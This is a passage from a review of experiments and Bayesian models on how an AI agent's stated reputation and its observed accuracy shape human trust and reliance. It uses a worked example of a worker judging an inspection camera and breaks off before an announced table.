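The two reputation experiments may disagree less than they seem to. When people play five rounds, a difference in their average trust can come mostly from the first one or two. The effect of past experience on trust in the learner was also small enough to miss easily. It was about 0.32 standard deviations, and an experiment with two groups of 126 would fail to detect an effect of that size about three times in ten.

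If reputation lasts longer in the Game of Trust, part of the reason may be how much people can observe. A Tetris player can judge a choice of piece almost as soon as they see it, and can soon judge several more, while the Game of Trust provides only five observations. How much a few observations reveal also depends on the difference between good and bad agents. Suppose a good agent picks a useful piece 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. The good agent will pick three useful pieces in a row 73% of the time and the bad one 3% of the time, so three turns are nearly enough to tell them apart. If the bad agent picked a useful piece 80% of the time instead, it would pick three in a row 51% of the time, and three turns would reveal very little. A reputation should therefore last longer when the agents are more alike, and how much longer depends on how many observations the person who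 heard it treats it as being worth.

But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because players in the Game of Trust learn exactly how many words their partner did, which is clearer feedback than players get about a piece in Tetris.

How easily people can test an agent probably matters more. Kulms and Kopp made testing very easy in *The effect of embodiment and competence on trust and cooperation*. In their experiment, 55 people played another game modelled on Tetris with an agent that offered nine suggestions over three games. People could ignore an offer, or look at the suggestion and then adopt or reject it. The agent always suggested the most efficient placement to some participants and the least efficient to others.

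People with the good adviser looked at an average of 5.3 of the agent's suggestions and adopted 4.4, while people with the bad adviser looked at 5.8 and adopted only 0.9. A false reputation would be unlikely to last in this game, because even people who expected terrible advice could look at it without risk.

In the Game of Trust, people also see what the agent did without risking extra points. But to learn whether the agent would do its half if she did only hers, Ruth has to stop doing the extra word. If the target is ten and she expects the agent to do at least four, she would give up a certain 2.75 points for either 3.75 or −5. If she has heard that the agent is lazy, she may never take that risk. If the agent adapts to her, as the learner does, she would then keep seeing it do less than half, and the bad report would appear to be true.

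People also judge different things in the two games. Becker varied the agent's skill, whereas the Game of Trust requires no special skill, so people judge whether the agent is willing to do its share. Skill is fairly stable, so an agent that has chosen good pieces ten times will probably choose well again, but willingness can change from one round to the next. The untrustworthy agent might do its full half for three rounds, and its program would then normally make it do less in the fourth. Someone who had heard that it was selfish would therefore be right to stay suspicious after three good rounds.

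*A Social Cognition Perspective on Human–Computer Trust* (2018), from Kulms and Kopp's group, varied a computer agent's skill separately from its willingness to cooperate within a single game. Eighty students in Germany took turns with the agent to place blocks in a puzzle. Each round had an easy block worth 5 points to whoever placed it and an awkward one worth 10. The participant suggested which block the agent should take. An unselfish agent accepted any suggestion, while a selfish one always insisted on the 10-point block. A competent agent put its blocks in the best positions, and an incompetent one put them in the worst. Both players received a bonus if they completed enough rows, which was impossible with an incompetent agent.

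Afterwards each participant received four tokens and decided how many to give to the agent. Tokens doubled in value when they changed hands, and the participant believed that the agent was facing the same decision, so giving was profitable only if the agent gave something too. The researchers used the number of tokens as a measure of trust, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Unselfish agent | Selfish agent |
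|---|---|---|
| Competent agent | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Incompetent agent | 2.45 | 2.10 |

Selfishness lowered trust in a competent agent by 1.5 points but made no significant difference to trust in an incompetent one. Participants trusted a competent but selfish agent about as much as an incompetent agent that followed instructions. Their ratings of the agent's trustworthiness showed the same pattern.

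The token decision is about whether the agent will be generous, so it may exaggerate the importance of selfishness, but puzzle skill had just as large an effect overall. The experiment didn't test whether a reputation for selfishness lasts longer than one for incompetence, because participants had heard nothing about the agent's reputation. It does support the underlying assumption that people judge an agent's willingness as well as its skill when its interests conflict with theirs.

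People may also suspect a machine of being unwilling to cooperate before they hear anything about it. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that people who knew they were playing against an algorithm expected it to be self-serving and refused to cooperate in team exercises, even though the algorithm tended to make generous choices. A report that an agent is selfish would seem to confirm what such people already expected, so they would have even less reason to check whether it is true.

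Willingness and the difficulty of testing are therefore the better explanations. They reinforce each other, because a person can often test an agent's skill on something small but may have to depend on the agent to find out whether it is willing. Ruth's camera has no points to win and no reason to shirk, so her situation is more like the Tetris game, as long as she can easily check the camera's verdicts.

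### Advice and appearance

People can react to an agent's appearance, as they can to its reputation, before they have seen the agent do anything. But appearance isn't information from other people, so experiments on it are only indirect evidence about reputation. They do show whether performance also displaces other kinds of first impression.

In Kulms and Kopp's experiment with the nine suggestions, half of the agents appeared as a virtual person called Sam, who blinked and breathed beside the puzzle. The others had no visible form. People playing with Sam asked to see their first suggestion sooner, on average at offer 1.2 rather than 1.8, before anyone knew whether the suggestions were any good. Once people had seen some, their behaviour depended mainly on the suggestions' quality. First impressions gave way to performance, much as in the Tetris experiment by Becker and colleagues, although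 in Kulms and Kopp's experiment the first impression clearly did affect behaviour.

In *More human-likeness, more trust?*, Kulms and Kopp (2019) compared advice from a computer, a virtual agent and a human. Participants played three rounds of a puzzle game, and the advice was either good or mixed. The quality of the advice affected whether people adopted it, but how human the adviser seemed did not. People still reported more trust in the more human-like advisers.

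In *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, Westby, Radke and colleagues describe this result differently, writing that behavioural trust was also higher for the virtual and human agents than for the computer. Kulms and Kopp, who ran the experiment, state the opposite, and their account is more reliable.

Westby and colleagues divided 69 people into 20 teams and gave each team 40 minutes to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. A voice assistant gave every team six clues, which were true for half of the teams and false for the others. The assistant spoke in either a human actor's voice or a synthetic one. Teams with true clues rated it as far more trustworthy, but the type of voice made no significant difference to the ratings.

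The large effect of the clues comes partly from the questionnaire. Several of its six statements, such as "The Puzzle Master gave helpful clues", are directly about the quality of the clues, so people who had received false clues could hardly agree with them. The lack of a detected effect of the voice is only weak evidence that the voice doesn't matter, because there were only five teams in each condition and the estimate was very imprecise.

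The experiment is more useful as an example of how testing an adviser can slow a team down. To check a false clue, a team had to spend time looking for a pattern that was not there. After 30 minutes, teams with false clues were 1.4 steps behind the others in a seven-step puzzle. Westby and colleagues report that several of them sped up once they realised that the assistant was unhelpful, but they realised too late for the group to catch up by much. The average gap was still 1.2 steps at the end, though it was no longer statistically significant.

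Human-likeness still affected trust ratings in the 2019 experiment, whereas reputation no longer did in the Tetris game. This may be partly because trust involves more than judging competence. Georganta and Ulfert found with their imaginary data analyst that people can consider an AI as competent as a human and still have less faith in its good intentions. A human-like adviser could gain that kind of trust without anyone thinking that its advice was better. Timing may also matter, because people see or hear a human-like adviser throughout the game, while the Tetris players read about their agent's reputation before they started. Researchers could test this by leaving the reputation text on the screen during play, which would also be closer to Ruth's situation if her supervisor praises the camera every morning.

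## Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

Stated and observed accuracy are both percentages, so researchers can compare them directly. They can also change one while holding the other constant. It is harder to weigh a paragraph of praise against bad moves in Tetris, because the two have no common unit.

Yin and colleagues did this in three experiments with paid online workers. Each participant predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates from an earlier study. For each one, they read a profile that included the person's age and field of study, what he or she wanted in a partner, and how he or she had rated the date. They predicted whether the person would want to meet the date again, saw a machine learning model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Halfway through, one screen showed them their own accuracy and the model's on the first 20 dates. They never found out which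 individual predictions had been right.

### How much of the effect survived feedback

Experiment 1 had 1,994 participants. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of people in an earlier test, and saw this figure again with every prediction. All participants saw the same predictions, and the feedback screen always showed the model's accuracy as 80%. The stated figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on a separate set of 500 people and chose dates on which all four made the same prediction.

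Stated accuracy affected how often people followed the model both before and after the feedback screen, but much less afterwards. Yin and colleagues measured the effect with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in a measure that is explained by which group people were in. Before feedback, η² for the switch fraction was 0.061, so stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. After feedback, it was 0.014.

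This looks like a loss of more than three quarters, but η² is based on squared differences. If the differences between the group averages halve, η² falls to about a quarter. To undo the squaring, we can calculate

spread of the group averages ÷ spread of people within groups = √(η² / (1 − η²)).

For the switch fraction, this gives 0.25 before feedback and 0.12 after it, so about 47% of the effect remained. The other two measures give similar results:

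| | η² before feedback | η² after feedback | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 | 47% |
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 | 43% |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 | 40% |

The last column assumes that people within each group varied about as much in the second half as in the first. If so, seeing the model's record once reduced the influence of its reputation by a little over half. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

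Before feedback, people who had read a stated accuracy of 60% or 70% followed the model about as often as those who had read no figure. Almost all the significant differences were between these three groups and the two that had read 90% or 95%. People therefore seem to have learned little from a modest figure beyond what they already assumed.

By contrast, an earlier experiment on detecting deception, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), found that people trusted a model's predictions more if they read any figure for its accuracy, even 50%, than if they read none. The advantage of the 50% figure almost disappeared when the researchers also explained it as a frequency. Some people may therefore take any accuracy figure as a good sign without thinking about what it means.

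### After a very good or very bad score

The 80% on the feedback screen was arbitrary, so Experiment 2 tested two other scores. The 757 participants read that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, and later saw that it had scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 dates. Before the feedback screen, those who had read 90% followed the model more than those who had read 60%. They still did after seeing a score of 100%, but after a score of 55% the researchers detected no difference between the groups (p = 0.51 for both fractions).

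With about 190 people in each group, that result is consistent with a true difference of up to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

Experiment 3 mainly tested the effect of observed accuracy. In Experiment 2, the people who saw a score of 55% and the people who saw 100% had worked on different dates, so the researchers could not compare them directly. In Experiment 3, all 1,042 participants saw identical predictions in the second half, after the model had scored 55%, 80% or 100% in the first. People followed the model more after a higher score, whether they had read that its accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy still mattered, even for people who had seen the model score only 55%.

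Experiments 2 and 3 therefore seem to disagree about what happens after a score of 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because the stated figures were 30 points apart in Experiment 2 and 40 points apart in Experiment 3. Suppose that people who have read 50%, 60% and 90% switch to the model's answer 30%, 33% and 37% of the time, and that an experiment can detect only differences of five points or more. It will detect the seven-point difference in switching between the 50% and 90% groups but miss the four-point difference between the 60% and 90% groups.

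This is plausible, but 50% may also be a special case. On a question with two possible answers, a model with 50% accuracy does no better than a coin flip. People who understood this had a reason to ignore the model, and nobody in Experiment 2 had that reason.

The experiments also differed in their second halves. In Experiment 2, the model that had scored 55% kept making poor predictions, whereas in Experiment 3, 80% of its predictions were correct. Participants got no feedback on these predictions, but they may have noticed that some looked implausible.

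*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) provides evidence against this last explanation. Its 1,224 participants did the same speed-dating task with a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% and an observed accuracy of 55% or 95%, and everyone saw the same predictions in the second half. Stated accuracy again affected switching only when observed accuracy was high. Averaged over both levels of observed accuracy, participants who had read 90% switched more by 0.19 standard deviations than those who had read 60%, and this effect was 0.41 larger when observed accuracy was 95% than when it was 55%. These figures imply an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations at 95% and about zero at 55%.

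The model's reputation therefore continued to affect trust when participants saw it perform well, but not when they saw it perform poorly. This may be because participants were right on 54% of the first 20 dates before they saw the model's answers. A model that scored 55% was about as accurate as they were, so they had little reason to switch to its answers, whatever its earlier test results.

### The model's confidence in each prediction

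Rechkemmer and Yin mainly asked what happens when people also see how confident the model is in each prediction. A confidence score is the model's own estimate of the probability that the prediction is correct. It is neither reputation nor observed performance, because it comes from the model itself and people see it before they know the outcome.

For half of the participants, the model's confidence was always between 50% and 80%, and for the rest it was always between 80% and 100%. After each prediction, people also estimated how likely the model was to be right. In the second half, the screen reminded them of the model's stated accuracy and its score on the first 20 dates each time. The table gives the difference that each kind of information made in the second half, in standard deviations:

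| | Belief that the prediction is right | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy (95% or 55%) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Stated accuracy (90% or 60%) | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| Confidence (high or low) | 0.56 | 0.06* | 0.04* | 0.02* |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Observed accuracy affected switching four times as much as stated accuracy did. Part of this difference arose because the study varied observed accuracy by 40 percentage points and stated accuracy by only 30. Per percentage point, observed accuracy still had about three times the effect.

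The model's confidence had the largest effect on what people said they believed about its predictions, but almost no effect on whether they followed them. Rechkemmer and Yin offer two explanations. People gave their estimates on the same 0-to-1 scale as the confidence score, so they may have used the score as a starting point without being convinced by it. Or they may follow a prediction only once their belief in it passes a threshold, so a rise that stays below the threshold doesn't change what they do.

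The design also gave people little opportunity to use the confidence scores. Each person saw a model that was either fairly confident nearly every time or very confident nearly every time, so they could not easily compare a firm prediction with a doubtful one. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* had found that people switch to a model's prediction more often when its confidence score is high. If Ruth's camera reports 99% confidence for one casting and 55% for the next, the difference may well influence which verdict she accepts.

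Stated accuracy can also change beliefs without changing behaviour. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI recommended either "Over 21" or "Under 21" to people, and some participants received information about its accuracy. Those participants gave the AI a 5.8-point higher chance of being right when it recommended "Over 21", but did not use its recommendations in a meaningfully different way.

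### Three rules for updating

Yin and colleagues also looked at how individuals changed between the two halves of their first two experiments. They considered three rules that people might follow after seeing the feedback screen:

- Stated against observed: trust the model more if it did better than its stated accuracy, and less otherwise.
- Self against stated: trust the model more if its stated accuracy is higher than your own score, and less otherwise.
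- Self against observed: trust the model more if it scored higher than you did, and less otherwise.

The rules often make the same prediction, so only certain combinations of figures can separate them. The table shows three, with made-up scores for the person:

| | Stated 95%, observed 80%, person 60% | Stated 60%, observed 80%, person 70% | Stated 90%, observed 55%, person 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
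| Stated against observed | Less trust | More trust | Less trust |
| Self against stated | More trust | Less trust | More trust |
| Self against observed | More trust | More trust | More trust |
| What people did | Followed the model more | Followed the model more | No clear change |

The combination in the first column is evidence against the stated-against-observed rule. In Experiment 1, every group agreed with the model more often after seeing it perform, including the people who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw it do worse than that.

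The middle column tests whether people decide how much to follow the model by comparing their own accuracy with its stated accuracy. In Experiment 1, 176 people scored higher than the model's stated accuracy of 60% or 70% but lower than its observed accuracy of 80%. If they were making that comparison, they should have followed the model less. Instead, those who had read 60% raised their switch fraction by 0.11 to 0.15. Those who had read 70% raised theirs by about 0.22, but there were only 30 of them and the increase was not statistically significant.

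The remaining explanation is that people compare their own accuracy with the model's observed accuracy, which fits most of the data. The exception, shown in the last column, is the group in Experiment 2 who had read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55% and did even worse themselves. They should have followed the model more, but their agreement fraction rose by 0.017 and their switch fraction fell by 0.012, and neither change was significant. Yin and colleagues suggest that the large gap between the model's reputation and its performance weakened the effect of the comparison.

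This analysis was exploratory and had no control group, because every participant saw the feedback screen. People may also have followed the model more in the second half partly because they were tired, since accepting its answer takes less effort than defending their own.

The analysis also mostly measures reliance, which can rise while trust falls. Suppose Ruth thinks she is right 85% of the time and has heard that the camera is right 95% of the time. Feedback then shows that she scored 60% and the camera 80%. She lowers her estimate of the camera by 15 points, as the stated-against-observed rule predicts. But the camera's advantage over her has grown from 10 points to 20, so she has more reason to follow it. The data therefore show that the rule doesn't explain how often people follow a model, but people may still use it to judge how good the model is.

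### Explaining what 75% means

If people compare an agent with themselves, they need to know their own accuracy as well as the agent's. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) examined whether people follow accurate systems too rarely because they do not understand accuracy percentages. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, using details such as income and credit history. Participants decided alone, saw an AI system's recommendation, and then decided again. They received ten pence for each correct decision.

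One group saw only the system's recommendations. A second group also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read this figure with an analogy that compared the system's reliability to the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast, the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people agreed with the system or switched to its answer. People who read an analogy made fewer correct decisions (48%) than those who read only the figure (55%) or neither (54%). All three groups would have done better by copying the system's answers, which were right in seven of the ten cases.

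Some participants objected to the comparison itself. One distrusted the system because they distrusted weather forecasts, and others did not know how punctual French trains are. But unfamiliarity cannot be the whole problem. In a follow-up, 248 people each saw all three analogies and relied on the system equally with each, although they knew far more about forecasts and vaccines than about French trains.

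He and colleagues suggest that people overestimated their own ability to judge loans. Someone who expects to be right 85% of the time has no reason to defer to a system that is right 75% of the time, even if they fully understand the 75% figure. This explanation fits the evidence that people compare the agent with themselves, but the researchers could not confirm it because they did not ask participants how well they thought they were doing.

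This result does not necessarily contradict Yin and colleagues' finding that stated accuracy mattered. In their Experiment 1, the effect came almost entirely from stated accuracies of 90% and 95%, and a stated 75% is much closer to the 60% and 70% that made no difference. Even the high figures raised agreement only from about 75% to about 80%, according to He and colleagues' summary. The loan experiment was also much smaller. With about 90 people in each of the groups that saw no analogy, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations at the usual significance threshold, and would have missed most smaller differences.

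In Yin and colleagues' study, observed accuracy eliminated the effect of stated accuracy only for the people in Experiment 2 who saw a score of 55%. In Experiment 1 the effect shrank but remained statistically significant. The claim by He and colleagues that observed accuracy "canceled out" the effect is therefore too broad.

### Why reputation lasted longer than in the Tetris game

In the Tetris experiment, the researchers detected no effect of reputation once play had begun. The difference from the speed-dating results is probably due in part to how people received the two kinds of information, though no experiment here has tested this directly. Tetris players read about their agent once and then saw its choices turn by turn. Speed-dating participants saw the model's stated accuracy with every prediction, but saw its performance only once, as a single number on a screen. Ruth would be like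 the Tetris players if she heard the praise on Monday and then pressure-tested castings all week. She would be like the speed-dating participants if 95% were printed on the camera and she received one report on its results.

Researchers could test this by showing stated accuracy once to half of the participants and throughout to the rest, and by revealing outcomes either one at a time or in a summary. Rechkemmer and Yin displayed the model's observed accuracy beside its stated accuracy throughout the second half of their experiment. Observed accuracy then had a much larger effect on switching than stated accuracy did. However, no group saw the score only once, so we cannot tell whether the continuous display was responsible.

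Some evidence suggests that seeing individual outcomes is not enough for observed accuracy to override stated accuracy. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people learned of an AI's successes and failures as they worked. They revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as probability theory required. If people update this cautiously, an AI's reputation could persist through a good deal of contrary experience.

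The results may also differ less than they appear to. Rechkemmer and Yin's average effect of stated accuracy on switching after feedback was only 0.19 standard deviations, and the Tetris experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect of that size.

### Experiments with language models

A speed-dating model outputs a one-word answer, whereas a language model can also output arguments for its answer, and people may know it by name. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that no earlier study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied the model's stated or observed accuracy. Two experiments from 2026 tested questions close to Yin and colleagues'. One varied what people read about a language model and which model they used, and the other varied how often the model was right.

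In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. An introductory page named a model and listed scores for its reasoning, speed and creativity, but often this was a better or worse model from the same family. A participant might read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5. Participants used the model they were given to recreate a picture, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms.

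Before the three tasks, people rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 if the page had oversold it and 4.79 if the page had undersold it. Afterwards, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close. Their main regressions analyse how much each person's ratings changed, so the regressions are better evidence that people revised their ratings than of how much of the gap remained.

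If a gap remained, model quality cannot explain it. Nobody can oversell the best model or undersell the worst, so the oversold group had weaker models on average. The quality of the finished work depended on the model people used, and the researchers detected no effect of its description.

The title's claim that people rate "the pitch" depends partly on another result. A person's feeling that the model had met their expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not. GPT-5 scored that quality, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Such noisy scores could hide a real link between quality and opinion. Participants would also have had trouble judging quality, because a funny acronym has no correct answer and nobody told them how well they had done. The speed-dating participants likewise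 didn't know how good the model's work was until they saw the feedback screen.

Jones and colleagues directly tested how much such feedback matters. People answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never. The researchers then measured whether the model changed the person's answer in the fifth. People learned the correct answer after each conversation in some experiments but not in others.

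With feedback, people accepted a consistently helpful model's position 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful model's position 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers detected no advantage for the helpful model. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult questions, which students in a preliminary test answered correctly only 47% of the time, so people could rarely tell from the conversation alone that the model was wrong.

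The models in this experiment differed far more in accuracy than those in the speed-dating experiments, which helps explain why four outcomes were enough. An adviser that is always wrong is also quite useful once people recognise it, because they can choose the other answer. But when people weren't shown the correct answers, even this difference had no detectable effect on how much they relied on the model. Similarly, if Ruth's plant stopped pressure-testing castings, she could watch the camera classify thousands of them and still have only her own visual inspection and the 95% accuracy her supervisor had stated to judge it by.

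## How a prior belief and a record of outcomes combine

If Ruth's plant keeps pressure-testing castings, she has two figures for the camera: the 95% her supervisor quoted and the seven out of ten she saw herself. Probability theory gives a simple rule for combining them, but she first has to decide how many observed castings her supervisor's figure should count as.

### The updating formula

Let r be the success rate that Ruth expects because of the camera's reputation. Let k be the prior weight, which is the number of observed outcomes that this expectation is worth. If k is 10, she treats the reputation as though she had already watched the camera judge ten castings and get a share r of them right. She then adds the real outcomes to these imaginary ones. After s successes in n tasks,

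estimate = (kr + s) / (k + n).

With a prior weight of 10, Ruth's estimate after her ten castings is (9.5 + 7) / 20, or 82.5%. With a prior weight of 1 it is 72%, and with a prior weight of 100 it is 93%.

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, under two conditions. The agent must have a fixed success rate, with each outcome independent of the others. The person's initial beliefs about that rate must follow a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves over values from 0 to 1. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration, uses the same formula with a prior weight of 2 to estimate how much a user trusts a system. It counts how often the user accepts the system's recommendations, rather than how often the system is right.

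Now suppose that two people hear different things about an agent, give what they heard the same weight, and then watch the same tasks. If we subtract one estimate from the other, the successes cancel out:

gap = (r₁ − r₂) × k / (k + n).

The gap between the two people's estimates starts at r₁ − r₂. After they have watched n tasks, it is k / (k + n) of its original size, so it has halved after k tasks. The table shows their estimates if one person heard that the agent succeeds in 90% of tasks, the other heard 50%, and the agent then succeeds in 80%.

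| Tasks observed | Estimate of person told 90% (k = 10) | Estimate of person told 50% (k = 10) | Gap (k = 10) | Gap (k = 1) | Gap (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The gap never reaches zero, but it can become too small to detect, as reputation's effect was in Becker and colleagues' Tetris experiment. Suppose reputation moved trust by one standard deviation before the game, and the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 0.35 afterwards. Reputation had then probably lost at least 65% of its influence, which requires k to be below about 0.54n. If this happened within three turns, players treated the reputation as worth fewer than two outcomes. If it took 20 turns, the reputation could have been worth nearly 11. An override therefore implies a very small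 prior weight only if it is immediate.

The same reasoning gives a rough prior weight for the speed-dating task. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, 40% to 47% of the effect of stated accuracy remained after people saw the model's score on 20 dates. Setting k / (k + 20) equal to these percentages gives a prior weight of 13 to 18. This assumes that switching and trust ratings rise in proportion to people's estimates of the model's accuracy, which may not be true. The stated accuracy also stayed on the screen, which may have raised its weight.

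### When a small prior weight is reasonable

How much weight a reputation deserves depends on where it came from. If Ruth's supervisor had only said that the camera was excellent, Ruth could not tell whether the supervisor meant 85% or 99%, or said this of all new equipment. A prior weight of 1 or 2 would then be sensible. A precise score would also deserve little weight if it came from an irrelevant test, such as one on iron castings when Ruth inspects aluminium.

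Giving so little weight to a large and relevant test would be a mistake. Suppose the 95% comes from 1,000 castings of the same alloy and shape as Ruth's, with the same share of cracked ones. Each of those counts as much as one she watches herself, so her estimate after seven successes in ten should be (950 + 7) / 1,010, or 94.8%. An estimate of 72% would give her ten castings more weight than the 1,000 in the test.

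Ruth may not know whether the test was relevant, but her ten castings give her some evidence about that. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that the 95% figure holds for her castings, and that if it doesn't, she considers every success rate equally likely. The chance of exactly seven successes in ten is 1.0% if the figure holds and 9.1% if it does not. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence in the figure should fall from 90% to about 51%, and her estimate of the camera's accuracy should fall to about 81%.

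A single fixed k can't represent this reasoning, because reputation carries less weight when experience contradicts it. Someone who quickly stops believing a credible report may therefore be rational, if what they saw would have been very unlikely were the report true.

### How little a short record reveals

People who give reputation a small weight have to rely on what they have seen, and a short record is compatible with a wide range of true success rates. If an agent succeeds 16 times in 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 56% to 94%. An agent with a true rate at the bottom of that range would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time, and one at the top would do this badly or worse only 2.5% of the time. The interval narrows slowly:

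| Successes | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

People in Yin and colleagues' first experiment saw this same record of 16 out of 20. The stated accuracies of 60%, 70% and 90% all lie inside the interval, and 95% is just outside it. So the feedback gave people little reason to dismiss the stated accuracy, and it was reasonable to keep giving it some weight.

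Someone with a prior weight of 1 would have based 95% of their estimate on those 20 outcomes, which luck can skew. An agent that is right 80% of the time will score 65% or less, or 95% or more, in about one in six sets of 20 outcomes.

### When failures count more than successes

So far, successes and failures have had equal weight in the estimate. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that allows their weights to differ. They wanted it to fit three findings from earlier experiments: a person's trust depends strongly on their trust a moment before, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilises as people gain experience with the same agent.

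In the model, a person starts with a stock of positive experience, α₀, and a stock of negative experience, β₀. Each success adds an amount wₛ to the positive stock, and each failure adds w_f to the negative one. Trust is the positive share of the total:

trust = (α₀ + wₛ × successes) / (α₀ + β₀ + wₛ × successes + w_f × failures).

If both weights are 1, this is the earlier formula, with α₀ = kr and β₀ = k(1 − r). As outcomes accumulate, the starting stocks matter less and less. For an agent with a constant reliability p, trust settles at

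p × wₛ / (p × wₛ + (1 − p) × w_f).

This equals p when the two weights are equal. If failures count three times as much as successes and the agent is right 80% of the time, trust settles at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. Here is the same calculation for other agents:

| Agent's reliability | Where trust settles if failures count three times as much |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 90% | 75% |
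| 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 97% |

Experience therefore doesn't always bring a person's trust into line with an AI teammate's reliability. If Ruth weighed failures this way and thought she was right 70% of the time herself, she would keep doing work that the camera does better, even after watching another thousand castings. If she instead counted successes three times as much as failures, she would trust the same camera too much, and her trust would settle at 92%.

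Ordinary updating can look like this bias. Suppose Ruth's estimate is 80% with a prior weight of 10, and she weighs successes and failures equally. One success raises her estimate by 1.8 points to 81.8%, and one failure lowers it by 7.3 points to 72.7%. The failure has four times the effect because she expected it less. To find out whether a person gives failures extra weight, researchers therefore have to fit a model to the whole sequence of ratings instead of comparing the average drop with the average rise.

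When failures count more than successes, each failure also reduces the influence of reputation more than a success does. Suppose a person gives a stated accuracy a prior weight of 16 and counts each failure three times. After 20 tasks, 42% of the stated figure's influence remains if there was one failure, and 30% remains if there were nine. This may partly explain why stated accuracy lost its effect on switching in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment when the model performed poorly, but it can't fully explain it, because the effect there fell to about zero.

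### Fitting the model to a person

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones. Each person steered the drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images, and could see only one of two displays at a time. The drones gave alerts that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. People rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

To predict one person's trust, the researchers first fitted the four parameters (α₀, β₀, wₛ and w_f) to each of the other 38 people to see which values were common. They then looked for the values that made the new person's ratings from the first ten trials most probable, while favouring values that were common among the others. After that, they gave the model one more rating every ten trials, and it predicted the ratings in between from the drones' successes and failures.

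The new model's root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. The comparison somewhat favors the new model because the researchers adapted all three to use only the drones' performance, and the older models normally also use other information, such as how often the person intervenes.

The model was also more accurate when people reported their trust more often, with an error of 0.059 for a rating every two trials and 0.085 for a rating every 25. Most people's trust changed little after the early trials, so a forecast that repeated the last rating might also have done well, but Guo and Yang did not include one in their comparison.

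For most people, the fitted weight was larger for failures than for successes. The starting stocks were on average more positive than negative, so people generally began with a favourable view of the drones. Reputation would enter the model through these starting stocks, but the experiment did not vary what people heard about the drones beforehand, so it doesn't show whether a good report changes the stocks as the model requires.

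The model also assumes that the agent's ability stays constant and that people learn at once whether it succeeded or failed. A later paper, *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024), relaxes the second assumption by updating the trust estimate at every step within a task. It counts a step as a success if a reward function scores the robot's actions above a threshold.

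### Three patterns of trust

The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted people by their average trust and by how far their ratings departed from the predictions, and found three groups:

- Bayesian decision makers changed their trust much as the model predicts, and it stabilised.
- Oscillators reported trust that swung widely from trial to trial.
- Disbelievers reported very low trust throughout.

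The first name is generous, because people in that group can give failures too much weight and still fit the model.

In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same groups in a different task. Their 45 participants guided a soldier through 100 houses. At each house a drone recommended either sending in an armoured robot, which was slow but safe, or entering directly, which was fast but could injure the soldier. The researchers counted a recommendation as a success if following it gave a better combination of time and health than doing the opposite. The prediction error was larger, at 0.127. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups.

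A larger experiment used a worse agent. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people work with a threat detector that was right between 62% and 70% of the time. They classified 91 people as Bayesian decision makers, 25 as disbelievers and 14 as oscillators. The average fitted weights differ greatly between the groups. The last two columns below calculate initial trust, and the level at which trust in a 66% reliable detector would settle, from those averages:

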